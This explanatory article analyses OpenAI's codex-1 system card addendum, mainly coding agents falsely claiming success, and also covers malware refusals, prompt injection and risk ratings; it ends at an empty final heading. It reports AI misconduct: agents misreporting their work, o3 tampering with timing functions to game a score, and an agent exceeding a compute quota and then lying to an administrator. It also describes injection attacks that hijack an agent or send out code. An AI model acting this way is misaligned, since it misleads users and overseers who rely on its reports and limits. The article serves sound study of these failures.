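# OpenAI's codex-1 system card addendum and false claims of success by coding agents

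## What is the codex-1 addendum, and how was it received?

Codex is a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to edit software and run commands without a person directing each step. OpenAI launched it on 16 May 2025 and, on the same day, published the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), an eight-page safety document about codex-1, the model inside the agent. The addendum covers malware, hidden instructions in code and ordinary programming mistakes. It also acknowledges that when early versions of Codex were given an extremely hard or impossible task, such as changing code that did not exist, they would often report that they had done the work.

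Researchers and users have seen this behaviour, which we can call overclaiming, in many coding agents. An agent overclaims when it reports that work is done, correct or tested without evidence for this in its own records.

### Codex at launch

To use Codex, a developer first connected a repository (a project's files and their history) hosted on GitHub. The developer then typed a prompt into a sidebar in ChatGPT and clicked "Code" to assign a task or "Ask" to ask about the existing code. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task ran in its own container, an isolated cloud environment preloaded with a copy of the repository.

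During setup, the container had internet access to fetch the repository and install other software the project needed. OpenAI cut the connection before the agent began work. The agent could read and edit files, run the project's tests, and use linters and type checkers, which look for faults in code without running it. Tasks typically took 1 to 30 minutes. The user could watch the agent work but not correct it partway through.

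At the end, the agent saved its changes inside the container and wrote a work report describing what it had done and found. The user could compare the report with a log of the agent's actions and a diff, which shows the changes line by line. The user could then ask for revisions, copy the changes to another machine, or open a pull request, which is a proposal on GitHub to merge changes into a project.

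OpenAI trained Codex to support its work reports with citations to files and terminal output. OpenAI also published codex-1's system message, the instructions the model receives before any task. Projects can include a file called AGENTS.md with directions for agents, and the system message required codex-1 to run every check in that file, even after changing only documentation.

All of this gave users the means to catch a false report, but they might not use them. OpenAI recommended setting several agents to work at once. Users who come back to a batch of finished tasks half an hour later will probably read the work reports first, and some will read little else.

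OpenAI launched the agent as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan got access on 3 June 2025, when OpenAI also began letting users give the agent internet access during a task.

### One name, several products

The name Codex has caused confusion from the start. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison counted four OpenAI products with that name: the new agent, a command-line tool, a small model and a model from 2021 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex*). The 2021 model, which OpenAI (2021) described as a descendant of the language model GPT-3, turned plain-language requests into code and powered GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant.

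| Name | What it is | Dates | In the addendum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (2021) | A model that turns plain language into code | 2021; OpenAI deprecated it in March 2023 | No |
| Codex CLI | An open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal on the user's own computer | April 2025 | No |
| Codex | The cloud-based coding agent | 16 May 2025 | Yes |
| codex-1 | A version of OpenAI's o3 model with further training for software engineering; the first model behind the cloud agent | 16 May 2025 | Yes |
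| codex-mini-latest | A smaller model for Codex CLI | 16 May 2025; OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026 | No |

The last row is the most likely to mislead. In the launch announcement, OpenAI introduced codex-mini-latest as a smaller version of codex-1 and, in the same sentence, as a version of o4-mini, a different model. OpenAI's product page, *codex-mini-latest*, identifies it as a version of o4-mini. The addendum does not mention the small model, so its results on false claims are for codex-1. A developer who used Codex CLI in May 2025 may not have had a model with the same training.

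None of these models is current. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes codex-1 as GPT-5-Codex's predecessor. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules GPT-5-Codex for removal from the API in July 2026 and o3 for removal on 11 December 2026.

### System cards and addenda

A system card is a document describing the safety tests an AI developer ran on a model and the safeguards it added. *System cards go hard*, a blog post by the software company Promptfoo, dates OpenAI's practice of publishing them to GPT-4 in March 2023. The model card, an older and narrower format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is still the conceptual baseline, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). Developers differ considerably in what they include. Across 100 model cards, the same review found technical categories present more than 90% of the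 time, while categories critical to safety were often present less than 50% of the time.

The Codex document is an addendum to a system card dated 16 April 2025, which covers OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Both are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI reported tests for forbidden content, invented facts and social bias, among other things, and gave outside organisations early access to run their own tests.

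One of those organisations, Apollo Research, studies deception by AI models. It gave an agent 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. Apollo designs such tests to push a model strongly towards a goal, so they show what a model can do under pressure but don't measure how often it does so in everyday use. Apollo also warned of a more ordinary danger, that the model might mislead a user about its own mistake and leave faulty code behind. A month later, OpenAI described a similar problem in a product built on o3.

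Because codex-1 is a version of o3, OpenAI published an addendum instead of a new card. It could rely on the April card for its assessment of severe risks and add only what was particular to the coding product. The April card's landing page (OpenAI, 2025) links to a second addendum, for a version of o3 in the company's Operator agent. Unlike the April card, the Codex addendum reports no tests by outside organisations.

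### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

OpenAI turned o3 into codex-1 through reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with coding-optimized Codex AI agent* (2025) describes the method as trial and error, in which the model receives a virtual reward for completing a task correctly and a penalty otherwise.

In rough outline, a round of training on coding tasks begins when the model receives a task and a working copy of a software project. It edits files and runs commands until it stops, then writes a closing message. A grader, which may be the project's own tests, a separate program or another AI model, scores the attempt. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this over a very large number of tasks.

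OpenAI trained codex-1 on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. It wanted the model to write code that looked like a human programmer's, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they passed. SiliconANGLE reported that codex-1 achieved 75% accuracy on a set of coding tests that OpenAI ran, 5% better than the most capable version of o3.

The weak point of the method is the grader, since the model learns whatever scores well. In an example from the April card, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked o3 to make a piece of software run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs the model tampered with the scoring instead. In some cases it altered the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. Similarly, if a grader checks the code but ignores the closing message about the work, training does not reward the model for keeping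 that message accurate. OpenAI did not explain in the addendum why early versions of Codex made false claims, but this gap in grading would be enough to produce them.

### What the document contains

The addendum opens with baseline safety tests that compare codex-1 with o3. OpenAI gave both models requests for 13 kinds of forbidden content and measured how often their answers stayed within its rules. Both had perfect scores in seven categories. codex-1 scored slightly lower in the other six, with a low of 0.96. On StrongReject, which tests whether users can trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 scored 0.97. OpenAI did not intend codex-1 for general conversation but ran these tests because users could still talk to it.

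Most of the remaining pages concern four risks specific to the product. OpenAI matched each to a set of safeguards:

| Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| A user sets Codex a harmful task, such as writing malware | Safety training; no network access; monitoring |
| Codex makes a coding mistake | No network access; no access to files outside the container; logs and diffs for the user to review |
| Codex falsely claims to have completed a task | Safety training; logs and diffs for the user to review |
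| Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the agent reads turn it from the user's task | No network access; no access to files outside the container; safety training; logs and diffs for the user to review |

OpenAI's addendum gives false claims of success their own row and section, separate from coding mistakes. This makes sense because users rely on the agent's report when deciding whether to check its work, so a false report can lead them to skip the tests or careful reading that might reveal a bug. OpenAI gave the example of users who believe that the agent has edited, built or deployed code when it has not, and called the behaviour a significant risk to the product's usefulness.

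In the table, false claims are the only one of the four risks for which OpenAI listed no restriction on network or file access. Such restrictions can keep an agent away from a remote database, but they don't affect what it writes to the user. The remaining safeguards are the user's own checking and the training, which raised honest admissions of failure from 15% to 85% on a synthetic test.

The addendum ends with a short section on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing whether a model's abilities could cause severe harm. OpenAI concluded that codex-1 did not reach the framework's High threshold.

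### Reception

The addendum drew little public comment. The fullest early response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He gave OpenAI credit for publishing a card at all, since the company could have argued that a research preview of a model that was not fully new did not need one. He did not mind that it was short. The section on false claims stood out to him first, and he thought the pattern was common in similar models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7. He welcomed the training but did not think 85% was good enough.

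Journalists wrote about the product. SiliconANGLE, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers* and McKay's *Meet Codex* did not mention the addendum. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Codex AI Agent for Developers* (2025) has one vague sentence about updated safety documentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex* came closest to mentioning it, with a pointer to a section of the o3 system card on malware safeguards. Neither these five nor Willison reported that Codex had made false claims in testing. Several did repeat that the agent backed up its work with logs and test results, which McKay thought was perhaps the most impressive thing about Codex.

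OpenAI's announcement may be part of the explanation. It linked to the addendum from a passage about preventing abuse, so a reporter in a hurry would have taken the addendum for a document about malware. OpenAI also wrote there that Codex "explicitly communicates these issues" when it is uncertain or when tests fail. The addendum does not support that unqualified claim, because codex-1 failed to make the correct admission in 15% of the synthetic cases even after the training.

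The early users whose reactions Mowshowitz collected liked the product's underlying model and its ability to run many tasks in parallel, but complained about its speed and unfinished interface.

A later survey supports his point that OpenAI deserved some credit for publishing. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. The project's website lists Codex as one of the four, alongside ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. However, its Codex entry cites page 10 of a system card addendum, and the May 2025 addendum has only eight pages, so the entry must rest on a later document.

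## How was codex-1 trained to admit failure, and how well did it work?

OpenAI's account of how it tackled false claims consists of two paragraphs on training, a table with one row of results, and a reference to the logs and diffs that users can inspect. In essence, OpenAI gave codex-1 many tasks that no agent could complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

### Tasks with planted obstacles

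OpenAI created these tasks by altering real coding environments to make them more difficult, which it called environment perturbation, and by generating artificial environments. The addendum gives two examples of the obstacles: a container missing important files that the task requires, and a container with a different repository from the one the task assumes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a function in dates.py, a file the developer has deleted. An honest agent would tell the user that it couldn't find the file. An agent that overclaims might write a new dates.py by guesswork, or change nothing, and then report that it had fixed the function.

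During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalised the model for producing results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limitations of the environment and uncertainty. The penalty could also apply when a task is possible, for example if the agent reports passing tests without running any. But a grader can only catch this by comparing the agent's closing message with the record of its actions, and OpenAI did not explain how its grader made the comparison.

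OpenAI's evaluation was narrower than its training. Its table shows how often the agent correctly stated that it couldn't complete a task, on a synthetic set of tasks with unexpected container or code states. OpenAI reports no separate figures for invented test results or for tasks that are possible but extremely difficult, although it had also seen false claims on such difficult tasks in early testing.

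### Why training can reward a false claim

OpenAI built codex-1 from o3, which already had a record of false statements about its own work. In April 2025, a month before the launch of Codex, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which described o3 claiming to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledged that o3 sometimes misreported its actions, claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't finished, or invented past experiences. It explained that during reinforcement learning, models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders, because attempts that succeed in this way earn a high reward.

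Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, explain why this would show up on hard tasks. On an easy task, the model both does the work and reports it, so rewarding one rewards the other. As tasks get harder, the work takes more effort, but claiming success remains just as easy. They suggest two ways a model could learn to overclaim. The grader may be unable to tell false claims from true ones, or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports. In the second case, nothing in training separates doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when users set harder tasks. Planted obstacles could help with both problems by adding training cases where the developer knows that a claim of success is false.

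Ordinary graders often give no credit for admitting failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that when a test marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" is never the best response. It lists SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass the project's tests, as one test scored this way. Using an AI model as the grader doesn't necessarily help, because such graders can rely on superficial signs of completion, such as confident closing language, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). The system message OpenAI published for codex-1 includes the line "Only committed code will be evaluated." This may just be a reminder to save changes, but a grader that evaluated only committed code would ignore the model's closing message.

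An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence that o3's training made it attentive to graders. The researchers took saved versions of the model from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool.

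The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before the researchers trained it on any documents, so its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version also showed a larger gap than the early version on a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

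These saved versions were neither the released o3 nor codex-1, and breaking a promise differs from writing a false work report. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any honesty score. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), warns that a model might keep its promises only because it infers that someone is grading honesty. Similarly, codex-1 might have learned to admit failure on tasks that look like planted obstacles without becoming more honest elsewhere.

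### An illustration of the incentives

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a developer can change. Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it claims success, the claim gets past the grader with probability q and earns 1 point. If the grader catches the claim, the agent loses P points. Admitting failure earns a points. Claiming success then pays better on average when

q − (1 − q)P > a

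which is the same as q > (a + P) / (1 + P).

| Penalty for a caught claim (P) | Reward for an admission (a) | A false claim pays if its chance of passing is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |

The model does not have to work this out, because training strengthens whichever response gets more reward. If false claims are not penalised and admissions are not rewarded, a false claim with any chance of fooling the grader gets more reward on average than an admission. With a penalty of 1 for a false claim that is caught and a reward of 0.5 for an admission, the false claim has to fool the grader more than three times in four to do better.

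*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same arithmetic to ordinary questions. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% confident of being right. In the illustration, the probability is instead the chance that a false claim goes undetected, so even an agent that is certain it has failed can expect a higher reward for claiming success.

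The effect of a penalty also depends on detection. If the grader reads only a persuasive closing message, q may be close to 1, and a large P does little because the grader rarely imposes it. So it matters whether the grader can see the record of the agent's actions. Smyth and colleagues also point out that a convincing final message cannot establish that the agent did the work.

### Why the developer plants the obstacles

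An agent rewarded for admitting failure may learn to give up on work it could have done. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, when they trained two small language models on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. When "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, the smaller model gave that response to every question. The larger one cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Every question had an answer, and "I don't know" earned the same reward whether or not the model could have found it.

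A developer who has deleted a file knows that the agent should report a problem, so the grader can reward an admission of failure on that task but not on an unaltered one. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a close equivalent in mathematics. They used an AI model to make solvable problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and replaced 10% of the training problems with these. The model being trained earned a reward for answering "I don't know" only on the altered problems.

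On a separate set of unanswerable problems, one model trained this way declined to answer 81% of the time, against 1% for the same model with ordinary training. It also declined far more often on unanswerable factual questions unrelated to mathematics. The training lowered scores on solvable problems by 0 to 2 percentage points on four tests and by 8 points on a fifth. The smallest of the four trained models hardly improved on unanswerable mathematics problems.

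It is also hard to make a task reliably impossible. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems by hand, about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems. Coding tasks are prone to similar mistakes. An agent might recover a deleted file from the project's history, or reconstruct it from the code that depends on it, and a grader designed to reward admissions of failure would then penalize good work. OpenAI did not report how it checked that its tasks were impossible.

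This kind of training also needs some honest admissions to begin with, since it can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows. When Jha and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to open-ended mathematics, the smaller model almost never said "I don't know" at first, and reinforcement learning alone did not teach it to. codex-1 started from a better position, admitting failure in 15% of cases on OpenAI's test.

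### From 15% to 85%

Correct admissions rose from 15% to 85%, a large improvement, but the result is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report the number of tasks, any error bars, or who or what judged the responses.

The missing sample size is probably the least serious of these problems. Even with only 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 85% would be about 7 percentage points, far too small to explain a 70-point rise. A bigger problem is that OpenAI did not say whether it kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, and its description of the test set closely matches the obstacles it used in training. If the same process generated both, the score may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of obstacle, and codex-1 could do worse on obstacles that arise by accident in real projects.

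OpenAI's most important omission is how often codex-1 wrongly gave up. An agent that answered every request with "I couldn't complete this" would score 100% on OpenAI's test. codex-1 did not do that, since it scored slightly higher than o3 on the company's coding tests, but a modest rise in unnecessary admissions of failure might not show up in those overall scores.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 tasks are impossible, and that the agent reports every feasible task as done and falsely claims success on every impossible task where it doesn't admit failure. The last assumption is pessimistic, because an agent could also stop without a clear answer. The user would then receive 4.25 false reports of success per 100 tasks before training and 0.75 after. The share of "done" reports that were false would fall from about 4.3% to 0.8%.

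These figures depend heavily on how many tasks are impossible. If 20 in 100 were impossible, training would reduce false reports from 17 to 3. The rate of wrongly giving up also matters. In the original example, training removes 3.5 false reports per 100 tasks. If it also caused the agent to give up on 4% of the feasible tasks, the user would lose 3.8 finished tasks. Many users would accept that exchange, since a false report can do more damage than an unnecessary admission, but they would need the rate of wrongly giving up to judge it, and OpenAI did not publish that rate.

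### What citations can prove

OpenAI's other safeguard was to make false reports easier to catch, partly by having Codex include citations in its work reports. Under the system message OpenAI published, an agent that has browsed files or used the terminal must add citations to its final response where relevant. A file citation gives the path and line numbers, and a terminal citation identifies a block of output and the lines within it. The agent must check that the line numbers are correct and that the cited material is directly relevant to the text before the citation.

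The rules also match the type of evidence to the claim. In a pull request, the agent should cite files in its summary of the changes and terminal output in its section on testing. A user who reads that all tests passed can then follow a link to the test command's output. A missing link is a reason to check the log.

Such a citation is good evidence that a command produced certain output, or that a file contains certain lines. It does not show that the tests covered what the user asked for, or that the agent ran them after its last edit. The agent may also have weakened a test to make it pass, although the diff would reveal that. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* sorts 339 unfaithful claims into four categories, one of which is misattributed evidence. A link to real output can make such a claim look more reliable than it is.

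Citations are least useful for detecting what an agent left out. If an agent claims to have reviewed every file in a project, ten accurate citations show only that it opened ten files, and the user has to check the log to see whether it opened the rest. The diff is more useful for the failure that OpenAI described in early testing, because an agent that claims to have edited nonexistent code will leave either no change or an unexpected new file. The user has to read the diff to notice this, and OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all of the agent's code manually before using it.

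### Is 85% enough?

Mowshowitz objected that 85% is a long way from 99%. In the example with 5 impossible tasks in 100, a rate of 85% means one false report in about 133 tasks, while 99% means one in 2,000. For someone who runs many agents at once, that difference could make false reports a routine nuisance rather than a rare event.

His deeper objection was to the method. He believes that a model learns to pretend only if its training rewards pretending, and that the habit is hard to remove. He argued that extra training against pretence helps, but that the problem will remain and grow if other parts of the training still reward it. He wanted OpenAI to find every place in training where a model could get away with falsely claiming to have solved a task. He conceded that this was a lot to ask, and he wasn't sure the result would be worth the effort.

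The illustration above supports much of his argument. In ordinary training, some tasks will be too hard for the model, and the developer won't always know which. If the grader fails to detect a false claim on one of those tasks, the model still earns a reward. Smyth and colleagues also doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, because they see pressure throughout the later stages of training to make tasks look complete.

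The mathematics experiment by Shi and colleagues is more encouraging, since altering a tenth of the training problems greatly changed most of the models' behaviour. However, their grader checked answers to ordinary problems against known solutions, so a confident tone did not raise the score. Graders for coding work often have no such simple check on what the agent writes about its own actions.

OpenAI wrote in the addendum that it expected "continuous improvements" on the 85% figure as it invested further in the training. It used a similar method for GPT-5 that summer.

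## What did OpenAI conclude about malware, prompt injection and severe risks?

OpenAI relied on training, monitoring and isolation to address the other three product risks in the addendum. It trained codex-1 to refuse to write malware and to ignore instructions hidden in code, and it ran the agent in a container with no internet access. It also argued in three short paragraphs that codex-1 lacked the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards.

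### Malware and legitimate work that resembles it

A coding agent that refused anything resembling malware would frustrate many honest programmers. OpenAI's example was low-level kernel engineering, which is work on the core of an operating system. Security software often runs there, as does some of the hardest malware to detect, so their code can look very similar.

OpenAI had trained its models to refuse harmful requests in ChatGPT, such as how to make illegal drugs, and those refusals carried over to related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell the drugs. For codex-1, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy on malware. The model should refuse certain high-risk requests and, in other cases, give only background or defensive information. When a technique has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should help with legitimate work without excessive refusals or hedging. OpenAI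 summarised the policy in one sentence and did not say which requests belong in which group.

To teach the policy, OpenAI built an automated system that produced prompts, code and container setups involving malware. It added borderline cases and attempts to trick the model. The code and setups matter because an agent has access to the project as well as the user's request, and the project can reveal whether the request is harmful. A request to finish a function is harmless in most projects, but not in a program that steals passwords.

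OpenAI then tested codex-1 on a large synthetic set covering many kinds of malware task, including ambiguous and dual-use ones, and the model had a refusal rate of 0.97. The rate was 0.98 on a "golden set" of cases from OpenAI's policy experts.

Those rates are high, but OpenAI gave no figures for o3, so it is unclear how much the new training improved on o3, which already refused some of these requests. OpenAI also didn't report how often codex-1 refused the legitimate programming work that the policy was meant to protect. This matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both tests.

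Another problem with the synthetic test is that its only score is a refusal rate, with higher marked as better, even though under OpenAI's policy codex-1 should have helped with some dual-use requests. OpenAI may have scored only the requests that called for a refusal, or counted a purely defensive answer as a refusal, but it did not explain.

OpenAI already had a test for unnecessary refusals, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as translating a question about bombs. In the April system card, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 0.84 on it. The codex-1 table has the same 13 categories of forbidden content but has no score for this test.

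codex-1 scored about as well as o3 on the general refusal tests and on StrongReject, but the general tests were too easy to reveal much. By September 2025 OpenAI was reporting a harder set in their place, because recent models scored close to the maximum on the old one, and o3's scores on the new set ranged from 0.67 to 0.96.

Refusals sometimes fail, and a user can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but repetition gives a developer something to detect. OpenAI added two monitors for Codex, both AI models with written instructions on what to look for. One checked for attempts to obtain malware, and the other for tasks that broke OpenAI's rules more generally. OpenAI did not report how accurate the monitors were or what happened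 after they flagged a user.

GPT-5-Codex, codex-1's successor, scored a perfect 1 on the golden set. OpenAI no longer reported the synthetic test, and it still didn't report how often the model wrongly refused requests. It was more open about this problem a year later, when it warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks on the far more capable GPT-6 Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

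### What the sandbox prevented

Because Codex ran in a container without internet access, a malicious user could not use it directly for attacks such as flooding a website with traffic or breaking into someone else's computer. It could still write harmful code for the user to copy and run elsewhere, so OpenAI relied mainly on refusals and monitoring to prevent malware.

The same isolation guarded against accidents. OpenAI pointed out that an agent with internet access might overload a server or delete data from a remote database, and that an agent on a user's computer might delete files or change settings by mistake. codex-1 could reach only the files in its temporary container. It could still write buggy or insecure code, which the user had to catch in review.

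Prompt injection is a harder problem because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text. An attacker can plant a command in a web page or a code comment, and the agent may follow it. OpenAI listed three possible results: theft of the user's code, destruction of data, and harmful changes to a program, such as a backdoor that lets an attacker in later.

Cutting the internet connection kept the agent from coming across malicious web pages while it worked, so attackers could only place prompt injections in the repository, the outside software it used, or whatever else the user had put in the container. If an injection succeeded anyway, the agent could not send data out or reach an outside database. Isolation protected much less against backdoors, because a backdoor could leave the container with the rest of the agent's changes, and the user would have to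 notice it in the diff.

OpenAI also trained codex-1 to ignore injected instructions. The training built on the instruction hierarchy, a method that teaches a model which sources of instructions take priority. In o3's training, system messages outranked developer messages, which outranked user messages. For codex-1, OpenAI added examples of attacks in a coding environment.

On a new set of prompt injection attacks, codex-1 scored 0.98 for ignoring them. OpenAI described two types: attacks that tried to make the agent abandon its task, and attacks that told it to do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. These are easy to score, but an attacker who wanted a company's code would probably disguise the command as part of the job. OpenAI did not say whether its test included disguised attacks, and it gave no score for o3 or for codex-1 before the training.

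### Internet access after 18 days

On 3 June 2025, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI began letting users give the agent internet access during a task. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this let the agent install missing software, upgrade packages and run tests that needed outside resources. Access was off by default. Users had to enable it for each environment and could choose which sites the agent could reach.

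OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "complex tradeoffs" and urged people to read about the risks. The company's documentation warned of prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware or vulnerabilities in the agent's output. In one example, a bug report contains a command that would send the user's latest changes to an outside website.

Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, thought the approach looked sensible but saw a weakness in OpenAI's list of approved sites. The list covered 71 domains that programmers commonly use to download software, and any of them might give an attacker a way to extract data. He therefore approved of OpenAI's advice to restrict the agent to types of web request meant for retrieving information.

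Turning on internet access weakened an argument that OpenAI had used for three of its four product risks. Mistakes could now affect outside systems. A malicious user could direct the agent at other people's computers, and the list of approved sites offered little protection because the same user controlled it. The argument weakened most for prompt injection, because the agent could now read pages that an attacker had written and might be able to send data out. The 0.98 score also became less informative because OpenAI had measured it on an offline agent.

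The safeguards that did not depend on the network remained, including refusal training, monitors, limits on file access and the user's review. OpenAI noted the change at the top of its launch announcement, but the addendum's landing page (OpenAI, 2025) still describes a container with no internet access.

OpenAI explained why it allowed internet access in the GPT-5-Codex addendum of September 2025. It had first offered Codex without internet access to reduce risks such as prompt injection while it gathered early feedback. According to OpenAI, users replied that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves how much access to allow. OpenAI also gave a practical reason: an agent may turn out, partway through a task, to need software that the user forgot to install.

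These are reasonable grounds for offering the option, but they concern what users wanted, and OpenAI cited no test showing that codex-1 was safe online. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that web access gives attackers more places to plant instructions. It described the same kinds of injection attack as in May, and GPT-5-Codex also scored 0.98. OpenAI advised users to limit access to trusted sites and review the agent's output carefully.

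### Why OpenAI rated codex-1 below High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers much larger harms, and defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three categories of ability that could lead to such harm. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs stronger protections, which for biology and cybersecurity include having safeguards against misuse in place before release.

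In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, decided that o3 was below High in all three categories, based on separate tests for each.

| Category | What High means, in brief | What OpenAI found for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Below High, but several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" |
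| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Below High; with 12 attempts at each, it solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises, but it completed neither of two simulated network attacks without partial solution code |
| AI self-improvement | The model is as useful as a highly capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Below High; it reproduced 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI staff and scored 18% on replicating research papers |

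OpenAI based its assessment of codex-1 on these results. It wrote that the additional training emphasised safety and a human-like coding style, and did not substantially change the model's most advanced abilities. As evidence, it cited tests such as SWE-bench, on which codex-1 performed similarly to the original o3 announced in December 2024. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that codex-1 was also below High in every category.

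The addendum does not include the scores, but OpenAI published them elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark with human-checked tasks, codex-1 solved 72.1% on the first try, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article about the launch. The December 2024 version of o3 had scored 71.7%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. OpenAI left out 23 tasks that it couldn't run. With the remaining 477, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, which is too large to distinguish the two models on this benchmark.

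That is very weak evidence about biology. In the April card, OpenAI used four separate biology tests and treated SWE-bench only as evidence about self-improvement. Even there, it cautioned that such tasks were much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. The argument for biology rests almost entirely on common sense, since it is hard to see why training on software projects would teach a model virology. There was also less room for error because o3 was so close to the threshold.

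Coding practice is more likely to make a difference in cybersecurity, since exploiting a flaw takes some of the same skills as fixing one. In September 2025, OpenAI again wrote that the extra training for GPT-5-Codex emphasised human-like coding style, yet it reported "significant improvement" on hacking exercises and simulated network attacks. It did not give the scores or name the model it was comparing with, so the coding training may not explain all of the gain. OpenAI reported no cybersecurity tests of this kind for codex-1.

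The choice of comparison is also odd. The April risk assessment covered the o3 that OpenAI released that month, which was a different model from the one it announced in December. OpenAI confirmed this to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a test of abstract puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version scored 76% at its lower computing setting, while the released version scored 53% at medium effort. The December model had the advantage of training on much of the puzzle set, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

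OpenAI could have avoided this problem by citing the released version of o3, which scored 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified, also close to codex-1's score. But o3 got that score at high reasoning effort, which lets the model work longer on each problem, while OpenAI tested codex-1 at medium effort. At the same setting, codex-1 might have been further ahead. The framework calls for testing models at their most capable settings, because a determined attacker would use them.

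Still, OpenAI's policy did not clearly require more. Under the framework, a further-trained version of a model rated below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. OpenAI also promised to publish test results in each tracked category for "major deployments", but it could argue that a research preview of a modified o3 was not one.

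Mowshowitz wanted more detail on this part of the addendum but considered the conclusion acceptable overall. That seems fair, since o3 was well short of High on the simulated network attacks and a modest gain from coding practice would probably not have closed the gap. But OpenAI already had automated tests for biology and cybersecurity, and running them on codex-1 would have provided far better evidence than a coding score.

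### Later ratings

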